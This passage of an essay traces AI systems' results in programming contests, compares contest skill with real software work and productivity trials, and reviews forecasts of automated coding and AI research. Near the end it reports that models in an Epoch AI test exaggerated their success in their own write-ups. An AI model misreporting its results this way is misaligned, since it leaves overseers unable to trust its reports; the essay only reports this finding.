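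Reasoning models then improved quickly. Codeforces rates its users by their results against each other, as in chess. OpenAI tested its models on simulated Codeforces contests and published the results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had a rating of 808, better than 11% of users. The reasoning model o1 reached 1,673, better than 89%, and its successor o3 reached 2,724, better than 99.8%.

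A specialised version of o1 competed live in the 2024 IOI and scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the permitted 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for gold. The model could therefore write good programs but could not reliably identify them. On the same problems, o3 later scored 396 within the limit of 50, without the elaborate hand-designed method that o1 had needed for choosing submissions. During training, o3 had learned to check its programs' outputs against those of slower, simpler programs.

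Other researchers' tests in the first half of 2025 produced less impressive results. *ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 118 problems from 11 recent ICPC contests and gave each model five attempts per problem, with feedback after each failure. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved an average of 3.1 problems per contest, compared with 7.5 for gold medallists and 4.0 for bronze medallists. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2.4.

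*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini could reach medal level on past IOI and ICPC finals. This is weaker evidence than a result from a live contest, because the models may have seen those problems and their solutions in training. Xu and colleagues reduced that risk in a separate benchmark by drawing mostly on contests from late 2024.

The most detailed of these tests, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), came out in June. It used 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, many of them collected before any solutions appeared online. It classed a problem as hard if a contestant needed a Codeforces rating above 3,000 to have an even chance of solving it. The best model, o4-mini, solved 53.5% of the medium problems with a single attempt and no tools, but no model solved any of the hard ones.

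Zheng and colleagues also sorted the problems by the kind of thinking they required. Models did well on problems that required combining standard techniques or following a long derivation, and badly on those that depended on one unexpected observation. Game theory was among their weakest topics. One example is a two-player game in which the solver computes small cases and spots a pattern. Problem B in Baku, which Gemini failed to solve, was much like it.

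That summer, AI systems did well in live contests. OpenAI's system beat all but five of the 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. Its main model was the one from the mathematical olympiad, which OpenAI had not modified for programming.

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an internal model ranked around 50th in the world at competitive programming and might be first by the end of the year. OpenAI solved all 12 World Finals problems in September, which largely supported his forecast, although the run was unranked and the competitors were university teams rather than the world's best individual programmers.

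### Contest results since Baku

The following summer, an OpenAI system beat some of the world's top individual competitive programmers in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. No human solved Problem C or E.

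These problems were the kind Zheng and colleagues had found hardest for models, as AtCoder's finals are known for problems that take a lot of thought but little code. The system made several failed attempts at the two hardest and took about three hours to solve the first. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said that six months earlier they could not have solved most of the set. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the system faced the finalists on new problems and without internet access.

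An NVIDIA system achieved a similar result in August. Ficek and colleagues ran it on the 2026 IOI problems before the organisers published them. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. The IOI did not supervise the run. NVIDIA's researchers had also tuned the system specifically for the IOI, so its score is weaker evidence of general coding ability than OpenAI's results are.

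No AI system has yet had a chance to repeat the Baku result at a later World Finals. The next one was scheduled for 15–20 November 2026 in Dubai, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but the ICPC now lists it for 4–9 April 2027.

### From contests to software work

A contest problem differs from most software work. The statement specifies exactly what the program must do, down to the permitted rounding error. The program is short and doesn't have to fit into an existing system, and a computer can check it within seconds. A professional programmer may spend days on a change to a system with thousands of files. Besides passing tests, the programmer has to find out what the customer wants and write code that colleagues can maintain.

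OpenAI has argued that contest skill carries over anyway. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported by users of open-source software, which the model has to fix by editing the existing code. o1 scored 8.6 percentage points higher than an earlier version of itself, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. The same models improved at both kinds of work, but this doesn't show that one improvement caused the other. A SWE-bench result for the version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on contest problems would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't give one.

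*Nemotron-Cascade 2* provides a more direct comparison. It describes a small NVIDIA model, the one that solved ten of the Baku problems after the event, and compares it with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 (points out of 600) | 439.3 | 348.6 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium problems | 27.6% | 17.8% |
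| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 21.1% | 40.5% |

NVIDIA's model was clearly better at contests but clearly worse at software work, even though its training had included fixing bugs in real projects. A model can therefore earn a gold-level contest score and still be a fairly ordinary software agent. Both models in this comparison are small, and the gap between contest and software performance may be narrower for the largest models, which have more general knowledge.

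SWE-bench still relies on automatic tests. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that came closer to ordinary work. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed that it had saved 20%.

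This result came from different models than the contest scores it is sometimes set against. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which did poorly on contest problems. The better of the two solved only 1.4% of the medium problems in tests by Zheng and colleagues. The trial therefore can't show whether a model that excels at contests would have helped.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI reduced working time by about 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought they were probably too low, because many developers were unwilling to take on work they might have to do without AI.

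METR's other measure, the time horizon, covers a wider range of models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5 in August 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A month later in Baku, GPT-5 solved Problem C, which strong teams had failed to solve with about two hours left. It therefore did much better in the contest than one would expect from its time horizon, although it may have had far more computing power in Baku than in METR's tests.

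The Remote Labor Index is even less like a programming contest. It gives AI agents freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to do, and human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, a month after the Baku announcement, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Many of the projects involve little programming, such as design or video work, so the low first score partly reflects weaknesses unrelated to code.

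The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% fits Le's expectation better than Russell's doubts. It doesn't show that contest skill was the cause, because AI companies also train their models directly on software projects and office tasks.

### The superhuman coder

The best-known forecast of automated coding in 2025 came from *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters care about this milestone because such a system could speed up AI research. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

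The group estimated the date in two ways, neither of which used contest results. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the level a superhuman coder would need. The other estimated when AI would match experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work, such as larger codebases and less feedback.

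A forecaster using these methods had little reason to change the date after Baku. GPT-5 had been public for over a month, and METR had already measured its time horizon. OpenAI's experimental model solved one more problem, but OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power the model used, so outsiders could not tell how much better it was.

The result was better evidence of how far reinforcement learning could go on problems with automatic checks. Three months earlier, no model had solved any of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. Those models had only one attempt and no tools, which explains part of the difference, but forecasters who had expected progress to stall at that level should have reconsidered.

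Some forecasters had expected even faster progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments for very rapid gains that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Such gains might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by then. Instead he saw progress only somewhat faster than before. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, which would multiply it by about 6.5 in a year. Historically it had doubled about every 210 days, which would multiply it by about 3.3. The Baku result was a striking success on the kind of task he had in mind, but it did not show that performance on longer software projects was catching up.

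### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project now forecasts a similar milestone, the automated coder, which is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to faster-than-expected growth in METR's time horizon and to Claude Opus 4.6's impressive performance at software work.

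By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They estimated how quickly this gain doubles and extended the trend to the level expected of an automated coder. Uplift measures the effect on real work directly, but engineers' own estimates of it can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed. The forecast dates for an automated coder changed only slightly.

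The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this as an AI so capable that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system would also have to do the coding, so the forecast implies automated coding by then too. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the researcher milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

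The forecasters' main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

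The forecasters then tried several ways of projecting the date. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

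The evidence supports the direction of the change better than the exact dates. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors, and had not worked out why their earlier model was so far off.

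METR's estimate also concerned tasks that are well specified, as contest problems are. Epoch AI, a research group, tested a more open-ended task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both models' write-ups exaggerated their success. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

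Epoch's result is a reason to doubt that AI will replace human researchers as early as 2027. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of a superhuman coder, which would only have to carry out research ideas that people had already chosen.
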